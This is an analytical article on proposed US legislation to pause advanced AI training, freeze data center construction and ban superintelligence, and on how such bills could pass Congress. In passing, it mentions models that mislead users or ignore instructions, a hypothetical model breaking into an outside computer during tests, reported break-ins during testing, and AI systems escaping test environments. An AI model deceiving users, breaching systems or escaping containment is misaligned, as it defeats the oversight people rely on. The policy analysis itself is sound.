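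Developers could keep building models below the threshold. They could also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers and passes on much of the large model's ability with far less computing. The sponsors want to punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar, but the word "circumvent" needs limits. Distillation falls somewhere between splitting one large training run between two subsidiaries to hide its size, which looks like circumvention, and choosing to train a smaller model, which looks like compliance even if the developer chose the size to avoid the law.

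### Whether the pause would stop safety fixes

Fine-tuning is also one of the main ways developers repair a model after release. If users find a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer can collect similar requests, pair them with refusals, and briefly train the model on them. This training modifies a covered system, and the sponsors' summary and release mention no exception for safety work. On a plain reading, the pause would forbid the repair but let the company keep selling the faulty model.

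The company could still put a filter in front of the model to block dangerous requests, and training the filter would be legal if it was a separate small model. It could also withdraw the product, or change the written instructions that the model receives at the start of each conversation, although a prosecutor might argue that changing the instructions modifies the system too. These measures would deal with many faults, but a filter can't fix a model's tendency to mislead its users or ignore their instructions, and it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

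An exception for safety work would solve this problem but create another, because the same training often makes a model both safer and more capable. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it both to refuse harmful requests and to be more useful. A company could therefore describe almost any improvement as a safety fix. Congress could require developers to report each fix in advance and show that the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities had not risen. But the pause would begin before the new department opened, so at first nobody would receive the reports unless Congress gave the job to an existing agency.

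The sponsors evidently accept that some modifications are desirable, since they want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would often mean retraining the model. The problem is mainly timing, and a short clause allowing supervised repairs during the pause would solve most of it.

### The alternative of freezing construction

Sanders's earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would limit the supply of computing power without restricting training. He introduced it in the Senate as S. 4214 on 25 March, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Under the text from his office, nobody could start or continue building an AI data center, or upgrade an existing one, from the day the bill became law.

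A site would count as an AI data center in either of two cases:

- Its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill sets no minimum size here and does not define "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts of power, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. The owner does not have to use it for AI.

Sites below 20 megawatts are therefore not automatically exempt. The power and cooling test would also cover some buildings that have little to do with AI, such as one housing a large supercomputer for weather forecasting. Racks of ordinary office and web servers usually draw much less than 20 kilowatts, so most conventional data centers would probably fall outside that test.

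A freeze on construction would not stop companies from training models above 10^25 operations. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site can run around 14,000 of them. At the speed assumed above, they would train the 200-billion-parameter model in less than four weeks. Companies already have much larger sites and could use them throughout the moratorium. S. 4214 would limit growth in computing capacity, so its effect would start small and increase as companies ran out of room on their existing sites. The pause in the later bill would stop large training runs immediately, but companies could keep building data centers and have much more computing power when it ended.

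S. 4214 would also require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale elsewhere. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of the United States. Those demands are so extensive that probably no country meets them now, so the bill would come close to banning AI hardware exports worldwide. The export ban has no end date of its own, so it would remain in force even if Congress ended the moratorium on construction.

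The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the bill before Sanders introduced it. Its director of federal affairs, Cy McNeill, told the Washington Examiner (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*) that a moratorium would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs and raise costs for families. The claim about internet capacity has some basis, because the bill's power and cooling test could cover large data centers that do little AI work. The claim about jobs is strongest for builders, because work on half-finished sites would have to stop. People who operate existing data centers could keep their jobs. The sponsors disagree about costs. They believe new data centers push up electricity bills, and they would require any later law to prevent this.

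### What would end each pause

Press reports of the superintelligence bill, including Stan's, say that the department must be "fully staffed" before the pause can end. In a release carried by Orlando Advocate, the sponsors instead say that the regulator must be "up and running" and must have set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The difference could matter because government departments are hardly ever fully staffed but can operate with half their posts empty.

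The moratorium in S. 4214 would last until Congress passes one or more laws that guarantee certain protections, and one of those laws must expressly end it. The protections include federal approval of AI products before release and measures to prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth. New data centers must create union jobs without raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving public subsidies, and local communities must be able to reject them.

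A later Congress would not really have to meet that list, because it could simply repeal the moratorium and provide none of the protections.

| Requirement | Who controls it | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: money for the department | Congress | Congress provides too little funding, or none |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a head of department | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | The president names nobody, or the Senate does not vote |
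| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: staff | The department | Shortage of AI experts willing to work for government pay |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: rules and reviews | The department | Drafting, public comment, lawsuits |
| S. 4214: a law that ends the moratorium | Congress and the president | Either chamber rejects it, or the president vetoes it |

Even with a cooperative government, the conditions in the superintelligence bill would probably take more than a year to meet. Before a major rule takes effect, a federal agency normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. Confirmations can take even longer. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but 44 Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless Congress changed the bureau's structure, and the Senate did not confirm one until July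 2013. The bureau opened in the meantime and wrote rules under a temporary director, but that might not have been enough to end a pause under a strict "fully staffed" test.

Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938, would avoid much of this delay by using an existing department. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial summary.

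### How an administration could shorten or prolong the pause

An administration can often weaken a regulatory law it dislikes by leaving posts empty, asking for little money and writing no rules. Under the superintelligence bill, these tactics would prolong the pause, which would last until the department was ready. A president who wanted AI companies to resume training would have to set up the department first, even if he opposed it.

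But he could build it quickly and badly. He might appoint a head who shared his views, define "fully staffed" as a few dozen people, and approve a short set of rules that almost any developer could meet. Agencies can sometimes skip public comment for good cause, and an administration might claim that the cost of the pause qualified. The annual adjustment could also be used to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, unless the statute limited the size of the change. That would free most developers while the pause formally remained in force.

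The president could also decline to enforce the pause. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. In January 2025, the day after the ban took effect, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the order several times. AI companies might be more cautious than TikTok's partners were, because their executives would risk prison. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so the next administration could prosecute people who had relied on a president's decision not to enforce the pause. A presidential pardon would remove that risk for past violations.

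These tactics would matter if the bill became law during Trump's term, because he has resisted recent calls for more oversight of AI, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. A later president who wanted to stop AI development for good could use the same clause to turn a temporary pause into something close to a ban, without asking Congress, by nominating nobody to run the department. The Senate could do much the same by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. Congress could limit both problems by setting a fixed end date, or a deadline after which an existing agency would take over the unfinished work.

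S. 4214 gives the president less control over ending the moratorium, which he could not lift alone, but more control over enforcing it. The bill sets no fines or prison terms for building illegally. It only allows the Secretary of Energy to inspect sites, demand information and make future permits depend on compliance. If the Secretary chose not to use those powers, a company that kept building would face little risk of federal action.

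### Charters, approvals and orders

After the pause, a company would need a federal charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before it could build or sell advanced AI. Even with a charter, it would need the department's approval before deploying each covered model.

Federal charters are unusual in the United States, where most companies get their charters from a state, often Delaware. The best-known exception is national banks, which need a charter from a bureau of the Treasury that examines them regularly and can restrict their activities. Approving individual models is more like approving new drugs, where a manufacturer needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval for each product.

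The comparison with drugs leaves much for the department to work out. A drug trial measures whether patients recover and what side effects they suffer. AI evaluators can show that a model failed to build a weapon or escape from a test environment under certain conditions, but they have no agreed way to show that it never will. If the department demanded proof of safety, it might approve nothing, and the licensing system would become a ban. If it accepted tests that found no danger, it could approve models whose dangers the tests had missed. The sponsors' release leaves this choice to the department, which would take advice from a board of scientists.

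According to Tom's Guide, the reviews could also slow releases for consumers. Large developers often release several models a year, so a six-month review could leave a company waiting for permission to sell a model that its own laboratory had already surpassed. Supporters of the bill would consider the delay a benefit, since they want the industry to slow down.

Approval before deployment would come too late to prevent break-ins during testing, like those of July 2026. The sponsors also want the department to monitor the most advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". The department could inspect models before release and probably demand access during training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, keeps inspectors permanently at each plant. A similar arrangement for AI would need inspectors who understood the technology and could keep a company's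 secrets, and the companies they inspected could offer them much higher salaries.

The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Researchers could still study a disconnected system by running it in isolation. For superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction, which would mean deleting the model's weights and every backup. A company can delete the files on its own computers, but destruction would work only if the department found the system before thousands of people downloaded it or a foreign government stole it, because nobody could then delete every copy.

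A cabinet department would hold all these powers, and the president could normally dismiss its head at any time. By contrast, Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission five members with fixed terms, and no more than three of them can belong to the same party. A president with direct control over charters could favour companies that supported him, or delay approval for those that criticised him. The advisory board would offer little protection, because the department could ignore its advice. But a cabinet secretary can act faster than a five-member commission, which would be useful if an AI system had just escaped.

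### Prison terms and the recklessness standard

The bill's maximum prison term is 20 years, for the most serious cases. Tom's Guide reports that the penalty would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who violated the law recklessly. This wording suggests that prosecutors would target people who direct companies or work on their own, rather than ordinary employees who follow instructions.

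Recklessness is a lower standard than intent but a higher one than carelessness. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American legislatures and courts use, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. His conduct must also fall far below what a law-abiding person would do in his position. Someone who fails to notice a risk he should have noticed is only negligent. If the enacted text didn't define recklessness, federal courts would probably apply something close to the Code's definition.

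Suppose a company's testers report that a new model broke into an outside computer in two of 100 trials. A chief executive who read the report and released the model anyway could well be reckless. If the report never reached her because the company was badly organised, she was probably only negligent and would not have committed this crime. If she had told the testers to put nothing in writing, a court might still convict her, because judges often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

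Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The objection is strongest where the law is unclear. Under the ban on "precursor characteristics", a person could go to prison for disregarding the risk that a model had a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and experts disagree about which traits those are. A hobbyist who kept a downloaded model after reading that it could hack into computers might also be at risk.

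The case for the lower standard, recklessness, is that nobody in the industry intends a catastrophe. If prosecutors had to prove that an executive meant to build superintelligence, she could reply that she had hoped to stop just short of it. Many serious crimes, including some forms of manslaughter, already require only recklessness. Congress could keep recklessness as the standard for the superintelligence ban but require knowledge for possession of a precursor, which would protect most hobbyists without giving executives that excuse.

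### Penalties for companies

The sponsors propose what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes it as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes a milder penalty, the loss of authorisation to operate.

For Anthropic or OpenAI, losing permission to develop AI would be nearly the same as being dissolved, because AI is their whole business. Google could lose that permission and still run its search engine and sell advertising, but dissolution would end those businesses too, over one division's violation. A court would probably hesitate to go that far. If the penalty is too severe for judges to use, it may deter large companies less than a milder penalty would.

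The government could take intellectual property and other assets associated with a violation through forfeiture. The most valuable asset would usually be the model's weights. Taking them would stop the company from profiting from an illegal system, but it would also give the government a possibly dangerous system, so forfeiture would make most sense if the government then destroyed the weights. Whether companies could claim compensation for halted projects is a separate constitutional question.

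Neither the sponsors' release nor Tom's Guide mentions barring violators from working in the AI industry, though other regulated industries have such bans. People convicted of certain financial crimes, for example, generally cannot work at an insured bank for at least ten years. A ten-year ban on working in AI might deter engineers more than prison would, since courts could impose it for violations too minor for a long sentence.

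S. 2938 relies on fines instead, which a large company can treat as a business expense more easily than the threat of dissolution or prison. LegisLetter puts the minimum fine at $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That would ruin a start-up, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue could pay it and keep going.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons law

The sponsors describe the AI bill's 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", which is only partly accurate. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the main federal law on nuclear energy and weapons, knowingly taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon carries a prison sentence of 25 years to life. That minimum is five years longer than the AI bill's maximum.

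A separate federal criminal statute sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for people who help a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear weapons programme. The sponsors may have had that statute in mind, although it covers help for someone else's programme and not the development of a weapon in the United States.

The AI bill could punish licensing breaches more harshly than the Atomic Energy Act does. Under that Act, someone who wilfully runs a nuclear reactor without a licence faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if he meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. If the AI bill's 20-year maximum applied to training advanced models without a charter, company executives could face twice the ordinary nuclear maximum, and prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness.

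## How a ban would have to pass the US Congress

The Senate and House versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, have not advanced beyond committee. The bill was unlikely to pass from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on milder AI rules, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

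Almost any bill is unlikely to become law. Congress enacted 362 public laws in 2021–22 and 274 in 2023–24, about 2 percent of the more than 15,000 bills and joint resolutions that members introduced in each period. An idea has a slightly better chance than this, because Congress often copies the text of several small bills into one large bill and enacts only the large one. But many of the laws that pass rename post offices or extend existing programmes, so a controversial bill has a lower chance than the 2 percent average.

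### Referral and cosponsors

The presiding officer of each chamber refers new bills to committees, nearly always on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who interprets the rules. The Senate normally sends a bill to one committee, based on the bill's main subject. S. 5493 went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, which handles technology. H.R. 10538 went to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, which handles the organisation of the executive branch, presumably because the bill would create a department.

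The House can also send one bill to several committees. According to LegiScan, a website that tracks legislation, the House bill for a data center moratorium, H.R. 9442, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in June and also to the Foreign Affairs Committee, for the parts within its remit. The superintelligence bill contains prison terms, which usually go to the Judiciary Committee, and instructions on foreign policy. If the Speaker of the House sent the next version to Judiciary and Foreign Affairs as well, the chair of each additional committee could delay it.

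Other members can add their names to a bill as cosponsors. The Standard reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the House bill's original backers. Sponsors usually advertise a long list of supporters, but the release carried by Orlando Advocate names only two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, which suggests that the bill started with few supporters. Congress.gov, the official legislative website, keeps a running count of cosponsors.

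Cosponsors show leaders how much support a bill has, but they rarely force action on it. The main exception is in the House, where a bill with 290 cosponsors, two-thirds of the chamber, can go on a special calendar for measures with broad support. The Senate has no equivalent calendar.

### Hearings and markup

The committee chair decides which bills get a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members debate amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. If the chair schedules neither, the bill stays in committee, and no one has to vote against it or explain why it didn't advance.

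Neither committee appears to have held a hearing on the bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Senate Commerce, has sponsored legislation that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, so he was unlikely to promote a ban. James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, chairs House Oversight. According to ExecutiveGov, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders in September to speed up work on pending AI oversight bills, but such a request doesn't oblige a chair to act.

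Democrats will chair both committees in the new Congress, which removes the most obvious obstacle, but a Democratic chair might still prefer a rival bill or rewrite this one at markup to remove the pause. Casar and Ansari both sit on House Oversight and could press for a hearing there. Sanders does not sit on Commerce. He is in line to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but that committee couldn't send S. 5493's successor to the floor unless the Senate referred the bill to it.

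### Reaching the House floor

The Speaker and the majority leader control the House schedule. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee first writes a resolution that sets the time for debate and decides which amendments members may offer. The House adopts that resolution by majority vote and then debates the bill. The Speaker effectively controls the Rules Committee, so a bill that the leadership dislikes rarely reaches the floor, even if the committee that reviewed it has approved it.

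A faster procedure, suspension of the rules, allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, but needs the support of two-thirds of those voting. Leaders use it mostly for uncontroversial bills, and a superintelligence ban is unlikely to be one.

Supporters can get around the committee and the Speaker with a discharge petition. Once a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days (roughly, days on which the House meets), a member can file a petition to remove it from the committee. If 218 members (a majority of the full House) sign, the petition can go to a vote after another seven legislative days. The signatures are public, and members of the majority party don't often defy their leaders so openly.

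In November 2025 a discharge petition signed by all 214 Democrats and four Republicans forced a House vote on a bill to release the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. The bill passed 427–1 because members who had not wanted the vote did not want to be seen voting no. A superintelligence ban might have a similar effect, since few politicians would want to defend a vote for AI that could overthrow the government. But members would have more respectable reasons to oppose the ban, because it would halt an industry and threaten executives with prison, while the Epstein bill required one department to publish documents.

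In the new House, Democrats could supply the 218 signatures for a discharge petition on their own, with about 40 members to spare. Sponsors would need the petition only if Democratic leaders refused to hold a vote.

### Debate and cloture in the Senate

Senate committees are easier to bypass. Under Senate Rule XIV, any senator can have a new bill placed directly on the calendar of measures ready for debate. But by custom the majority leader decides which measures the Senate takes up, so this achieves little without the leader's support.

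Most Senate debate has no time limit, so opponents can block a bill by refusing to let debate end. This tactic is called the filibuster, and today senators usually don't have to stand and speak to sustain it. The Senate can end debate through cloture, which needs the votes of three-fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 when every seat is filled, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

A determined minority can make the majority win cloture twice, first on the motion to begin debating the bill and then on the bill itself. Senators normally can't vote on cloture until the second day after the majority files for it, and up to 30 hours of further debate can follow each successful vote. A contested bill can easily take a week or two of Senate time, so a majority leader who doubts that there are 60 votes will often not bring it up.

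The majority could abolish the 60-vote requirement. In 2013 Senate Democrats reinterpreted the rules by a simple majority vote so that most nominees needed only a majority, and Republicans extended this to the Supreme Court in 2017. Democrats tried to make an exception for a voting rights bill in January 2022 but lost 52–48 because two Democrats refused. With 56 seats, they could lose five votes and still succeed. But a superintelligence ban would be an odd first use for such a change, and Republicans could use the lower threshold themselves when they next won the Senate.

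### One text, the president's signature and the veto

S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 are separate bills even where their wording matches. If the House passed one and the Senate passed the other, neither could go to the president until one chamber passed the other's bill unchanged. When the versions differ, the chambers either send amendments back and forth or appoint members to a conference committee, which negotiates a single text. Both chambers must then approve that text without amending it, and opponents in the Senate can filibuster again.

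The negotiations could change the bill substantially. The House might pass the full bill while the Senate passes only the ban on superintelligence, without the pause or the department. If the chambers could not agree on one text, the ban would fail too, even though both had voted for it.

The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or return it with his objections. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and he can't return it. In that case the bill dies by "pocket veto", which Congress cannot override. To prevent this, sponsors would need to get the bill to him well before a final adjournment.

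Congress can override an ordinary veto if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber support the override, provided a majority of members is present. Absences lower the number of votes needed for an override, but not for cloture. If 20 of the 435 House members did not vote, an override would take 277 votes instead of 290. From 1789 to January 2025, presidents vetoed about 2,600 bills, and Congress overrode 112 of those vetoes.

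### The end of the 119th Congress

Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, when both bills and any discharge petition on them will lapse. Supporters will have to sign up again as cosponsors of any new version in the next Congress. Committees can still use evidence from earlier hearings, but there is apparently none for this bill.

Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill and can fix the text when he does. He could define "fully staffed", add an exception for safety repairs or narrow the precursor list without persuading a committee to amend the bill. The new bill would also have a full two years to pass, whereas the September version had little more than three months, with an election in the middle.

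The sponsors said in September that the bill should be a top legislative priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams. Democrats won both, but their leaders' agenda for the first 100 days focuses instead on the cost of living and on investigating the Trump administration, with early votes on Medicaid cuts and health insurance tax credits, as The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports.

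### The votes in the new Congress

Republicans held the outgoing Senate 53–47, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reports that Democrats will hold the new one 56–44, a result that became final when Mary Peltola won in Alaska. The Democratic total includes Sanders, an independent who sits with the party.

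By 24 November, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with one race in Minnesota and two in Louisiana still open, The Korea Times reports. On 22 November, CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* described the Democratic majority, then at 258 seats, as the largest for either party in a general election in three decades.

The table assumes that every Democrat votes for the ban, that every member votes and that no seat is vacant.

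| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | None |
| House override of a veto | 290 | At least 259 | 28 to 31, depending on the open races |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Cloture would require votes from four Republicans, or one in eleven Senate Republicans. In the outgoing Senate it would have required 13. An override is much harder, because a quarter of Senate Republicans and about one in six House Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party.

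Democrats are also unlikely to vote unanimously for a bill that could make existing products illegal. If a tenth of them in each chamber voted no, the remaining 233 in the House could still pass the ban. But supporters would need ten Republican senators for cloture, and overriding a veto would take 17 Republican senators and 57 House Republicans.

Trump opposes a ban, so for now a bill would need enough votes to override his veto. The 67 senators needed for an override would be more than the 60 needed to end a filibuster, so abolishing the filibuster would not help a bill that the president was going to veto. The filibuster would become the main obstacle only if Trump changed his mind or a successor who supported a ban took office in January 2029, and by then another election will have changed the numbers in both chambers.

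### Attaching a ban to a defence or spending bill

Sponsors who can't get a vote on their own bill often try to add it to one that Congress feels it has to pass. In 2024, Congress passed the TikTok law as part of a foreign aid package.

Members of Congress often attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year since 1961. A ban on AI capable of overthrowing the government has an obvious connection with defence. The House requires amendments to be relevant to the bill, though the Rules Committee can arrange a waiver. The Senate generally imposes this requirement only after it votes for cloture, which limits further debate.

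The harder part is the final negotiation between the leaders of the two armed services committees. They want a bill that both chambers will pass, so they tend to drop anything that might lose votes. In late 2025 the White House and House Republican leaders tried to use the defence bill to override state AI laws. Members of both parties objected, and the negotiators left the provision out, although it had much more powerful backers than a superintelligence ban would have.

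A defence bill is also somewhat harder to veto, since it authorises military pay and equipment. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. Many Republicans voted to override his veto of a bill they had already supported, but if the bill had included a superintelligence ban, they might have demanded that it be removed before they supported the bill in the first place.

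Congress often attaches riders to spending bills, typically to forbid the government to spend money on a particular activity. A rider could stop federal agencies from buying or funding advanced AI, but it wouldn't bind a private company that used its own money, and it would normally expire with the spending bill after a year. Congress could put a full ban into a spending bill if the leaders of both chambers agreed, but sponsors would need the same political support as for a separate law.

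### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster. Under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit. The resulting bill gets at most 20 hours of debate in the Senate, so it can pass with a simple majority. Both parties have used the procedure for their largest tax and spending laws.

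The Byrd rule keeps policy unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills. A senator can object to any provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its main purpose. The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the parliamentarian's advice. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the same number as cloture.

A ban on superintelligence almost certainly could not pass through reconciliation, because the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to the policy. The ban would not itself spend or raise money, and the revenue from fines for violations would be incidental to stopping the technology. In 2021 Democrats tried to use reconciliation to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would add $54 billion to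 deficits over ten years, but the Senate parliamentarian still advised that its budget effect was incidental and that it broke the rule.

In 2025, the Republican-led House passed a reconciliation bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian found that the new version complied with the Byrd rule. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

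Sponsors of a superintelligence ban could copy the method by taxing large training runs. Section 3's example run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations cost about $17 million in chip rental. A $1 billion tax on each such run would be nearly 60 times that, enough to stop most companies. But if it stopped all of them, it would raise no money, and opponents would argue that the tax had no real budgetary purpose. A lower tax would raise revenue because companies would pay it and keep training. Congress could also withdraw tax deductions for research above the threshold, which would make training more expensive without forbidding it.

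Congress could more plausibly use reconciliation to fund the new department, if another law created it and gave it its powers. The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other bill.

### Paying for the department and confirming its head

The ban and the pause would take effect on enactment, but the government would still need a working department. Roll Call reports that the bill would require companies to submit plans to the department before developing a system, so the department would need specialists who could judge a model before it was built.

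Congress usually creates an agency in one law and funds it in another. The first law may name a sum, but the agency cannot spend money until Congress passes the second, an appropriation. Appropriations are normally annual, go through different committees and need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. A minority that had lost the vote on the ban could therefore contest the agency's budget every year. Sponsors could avoid this by writing several years of funding into the original statute.

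The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a rough guide to what an AI department would cost. It employs almost 3,000 people and spends a little under $1 billion a year, most of which it recovers in fees from the companies it regulates. An AI department could charge for charters and approvals too, but it couldn't issue charters until it had opened and written its rules, so taxpayers would have to cover the whole cost during the pause.

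If Congress and the president failed to agree on spending, most of the department would have to close. The shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. During a similar one, the pause would stay in force while the staff responsible for ending it were furloughed.

Confirmation needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could confirm a nominee without Republican help. They could also block one, as CBS News pointed out when they won the chamber. But only the president can nominate, so if Congress had enacted the ban over Trump's veto, he would still choose the department's first head. Democratic senators would then have to decide whether an unsympathetic head was better than none. Cabinet departments also have a dozen or more other posts that need confirmation, and a strict reading of "fully staffed" might include all of them.

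An acting head might not solve the problem, because it is unclear whether the federal law on vacancies covers a post that nobody has ever held. The law lets officials temporarily fill a post whose holder has died, resigned or become unable to serve. The bill could settle the question by naming an official to run the department until the Senate confirmed someone.

Congress has sometimes set up departments quickly. President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The Senate confirmed its first secretary, Tom Ridge, 94–0 the following January, and the department opened two days later. But it absorbed 22 existing agencies with about 170,000 staff and had the president's enthusiastic support. An AI department could borrow experts from the Commerce and Energy departments, but would have to recruit most of its experts itself.

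### The human cloning bans of 2001 and 2003

Congress has tried before to ban a technology that hardly anyone defended. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg, which contains most of the egg's DNA, with the DNA of an adult sheep. If the method worked in people, a doctor could implant the resulting embryo in a woman's womb to produce a baby, or a laboratory could take stem cells from it for medical research, destroying it.

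Very few members of Congress wanted to allow the cloning of babies, but members disagreed about cloning for research. In February 1998, Republican leaders brought a bill to the Senate floor that would have prohibited the cloning technique for both purposes. Patient groups and scientists objected that the bill would block possible treatments for diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. A cloture vote to end debate failed, with 42 senators in favour and 54 against.

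Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, sponsored the next serious attempt, the Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001. It would have banned creating cloned human embryos for any purpose. Violators would have faced up to ten years in prison and, if they did it for profit, a civil penalty of at least $1 million. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that would have banned only cloning to start a pregnancy. The House rejected the substitute 249–178, then passed Weldon's bill 265–162 on 31 July 2001. President Bush supported the bill.

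Democrats had taken control of the Senate a few weeks earlier. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored a full ban like Weldon's. A rival group, including the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy and the Republicans Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch, wanted to ban cloning to produce babies but allow it for research. Because Hatch opposed abortion, his position made it harder to treat the cloning dispute as a simple extension of the abortion dispute.

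Neither group could count on 60 votes. In June 2002 the leaders failed to agree on terms for debating the two bills, and the Senate voted on neither. Brownback tried to attach a narrower measure, a ban on patenting cloned embryos, to a terrorism insurance bill. The Senate invoked cloture on that bill, which ruled out unrelated amendments, including his. Weldon's bill expired at the end of that Congress.

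Weldon reintroduced the bill, and the House passed the new version on 27 February 2003 by 241–155, after rejecting another substitute that would have allowed research. Republicans now controlled the Senate as well as the House and the presidency, but the bill never reached a Senate vote because they had only 51 seats and several of their senators, including Hatch, favoured research cloning.

Everyone supported a ban on cloning babies, but a compromise limited to that was hard to agree on. Opponents of all cloning believed it would be worse than no law, because it would let laboratories create embryos and then, by making it a crime to implant them, in effect require the laboratories to destroy them. Supporters of research feared that a full ban would be very hard to reverse. The Food and Drug Administration also claimed that it could already stop anyone from trying to clone a baby, which made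 both sides more comfortable with passing no law.

The AI bill could lose votes in the same way. Its ban on superintelligence might attract members who would never vote for a pause on advanced AI or for criminal penalties tied to precursor characteristics, just as the cloning bill lost senators who were willing to ban cloned babies. The AI bill also starts from a weaker position, because Weldon had the president's support and won 62 percent of the House vote, and cloning embryos was not yet a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a moral objection to a narrow ban divided the cloning debate, and the AI bill's opponents have no such objection, so Sanders and Casar might find it easier to drop the pause and keep the rest.

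When a bill is split, the narrower part can still fail. In June 2007, Democratic leaders brought a ban limited to cloning babies to the House floor under suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. It lost 213–204 because members who wanted to ban all human cloning voted against it. The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a human being.

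## How a ban would have to pass the UK Parliament and other legislatures

In 2001 Britain took less than three weeks to ban the cloning of babies. On 15 November the High Court ruled that the law on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos, so no statute stopped a doctor from implanting one in a woman. Six days later the government introduced a bill to make this a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and it became law on 4 December. The bill did not ban cloning for research, a compromise that the US Senate failed to reach the following year.

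It passed that quickly because ministers wanted it. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable. The House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year, and no monarch has refused royal assent since 1708. Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in 2024, so a Labour government that wanted to ban superintelligence could almost certainly do so. Its control of the Commons also lets a government stop a bill it opposes, often without a vote. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP but not a minister, and the government does not support his bill.

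### The Ten Minute Rule and the queue

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, according to the UK Parliament's calendar, *What's on* (2026). The rule lets an MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. One opponent may reply for as long, and the House then decides whether to let the MP introduce the bill. Agreeing to this does not mean that the House approves of the bill's contents. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks Westminster, a bill needs only a title and a short summary at that stage, and the full text may not exist yet. Parliament lists Sobel's bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security" that ControlAI used in its draft.

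MPs who are not ministers can introduce a bill in three ways, and the choice largely decides when the Commons will debate it.

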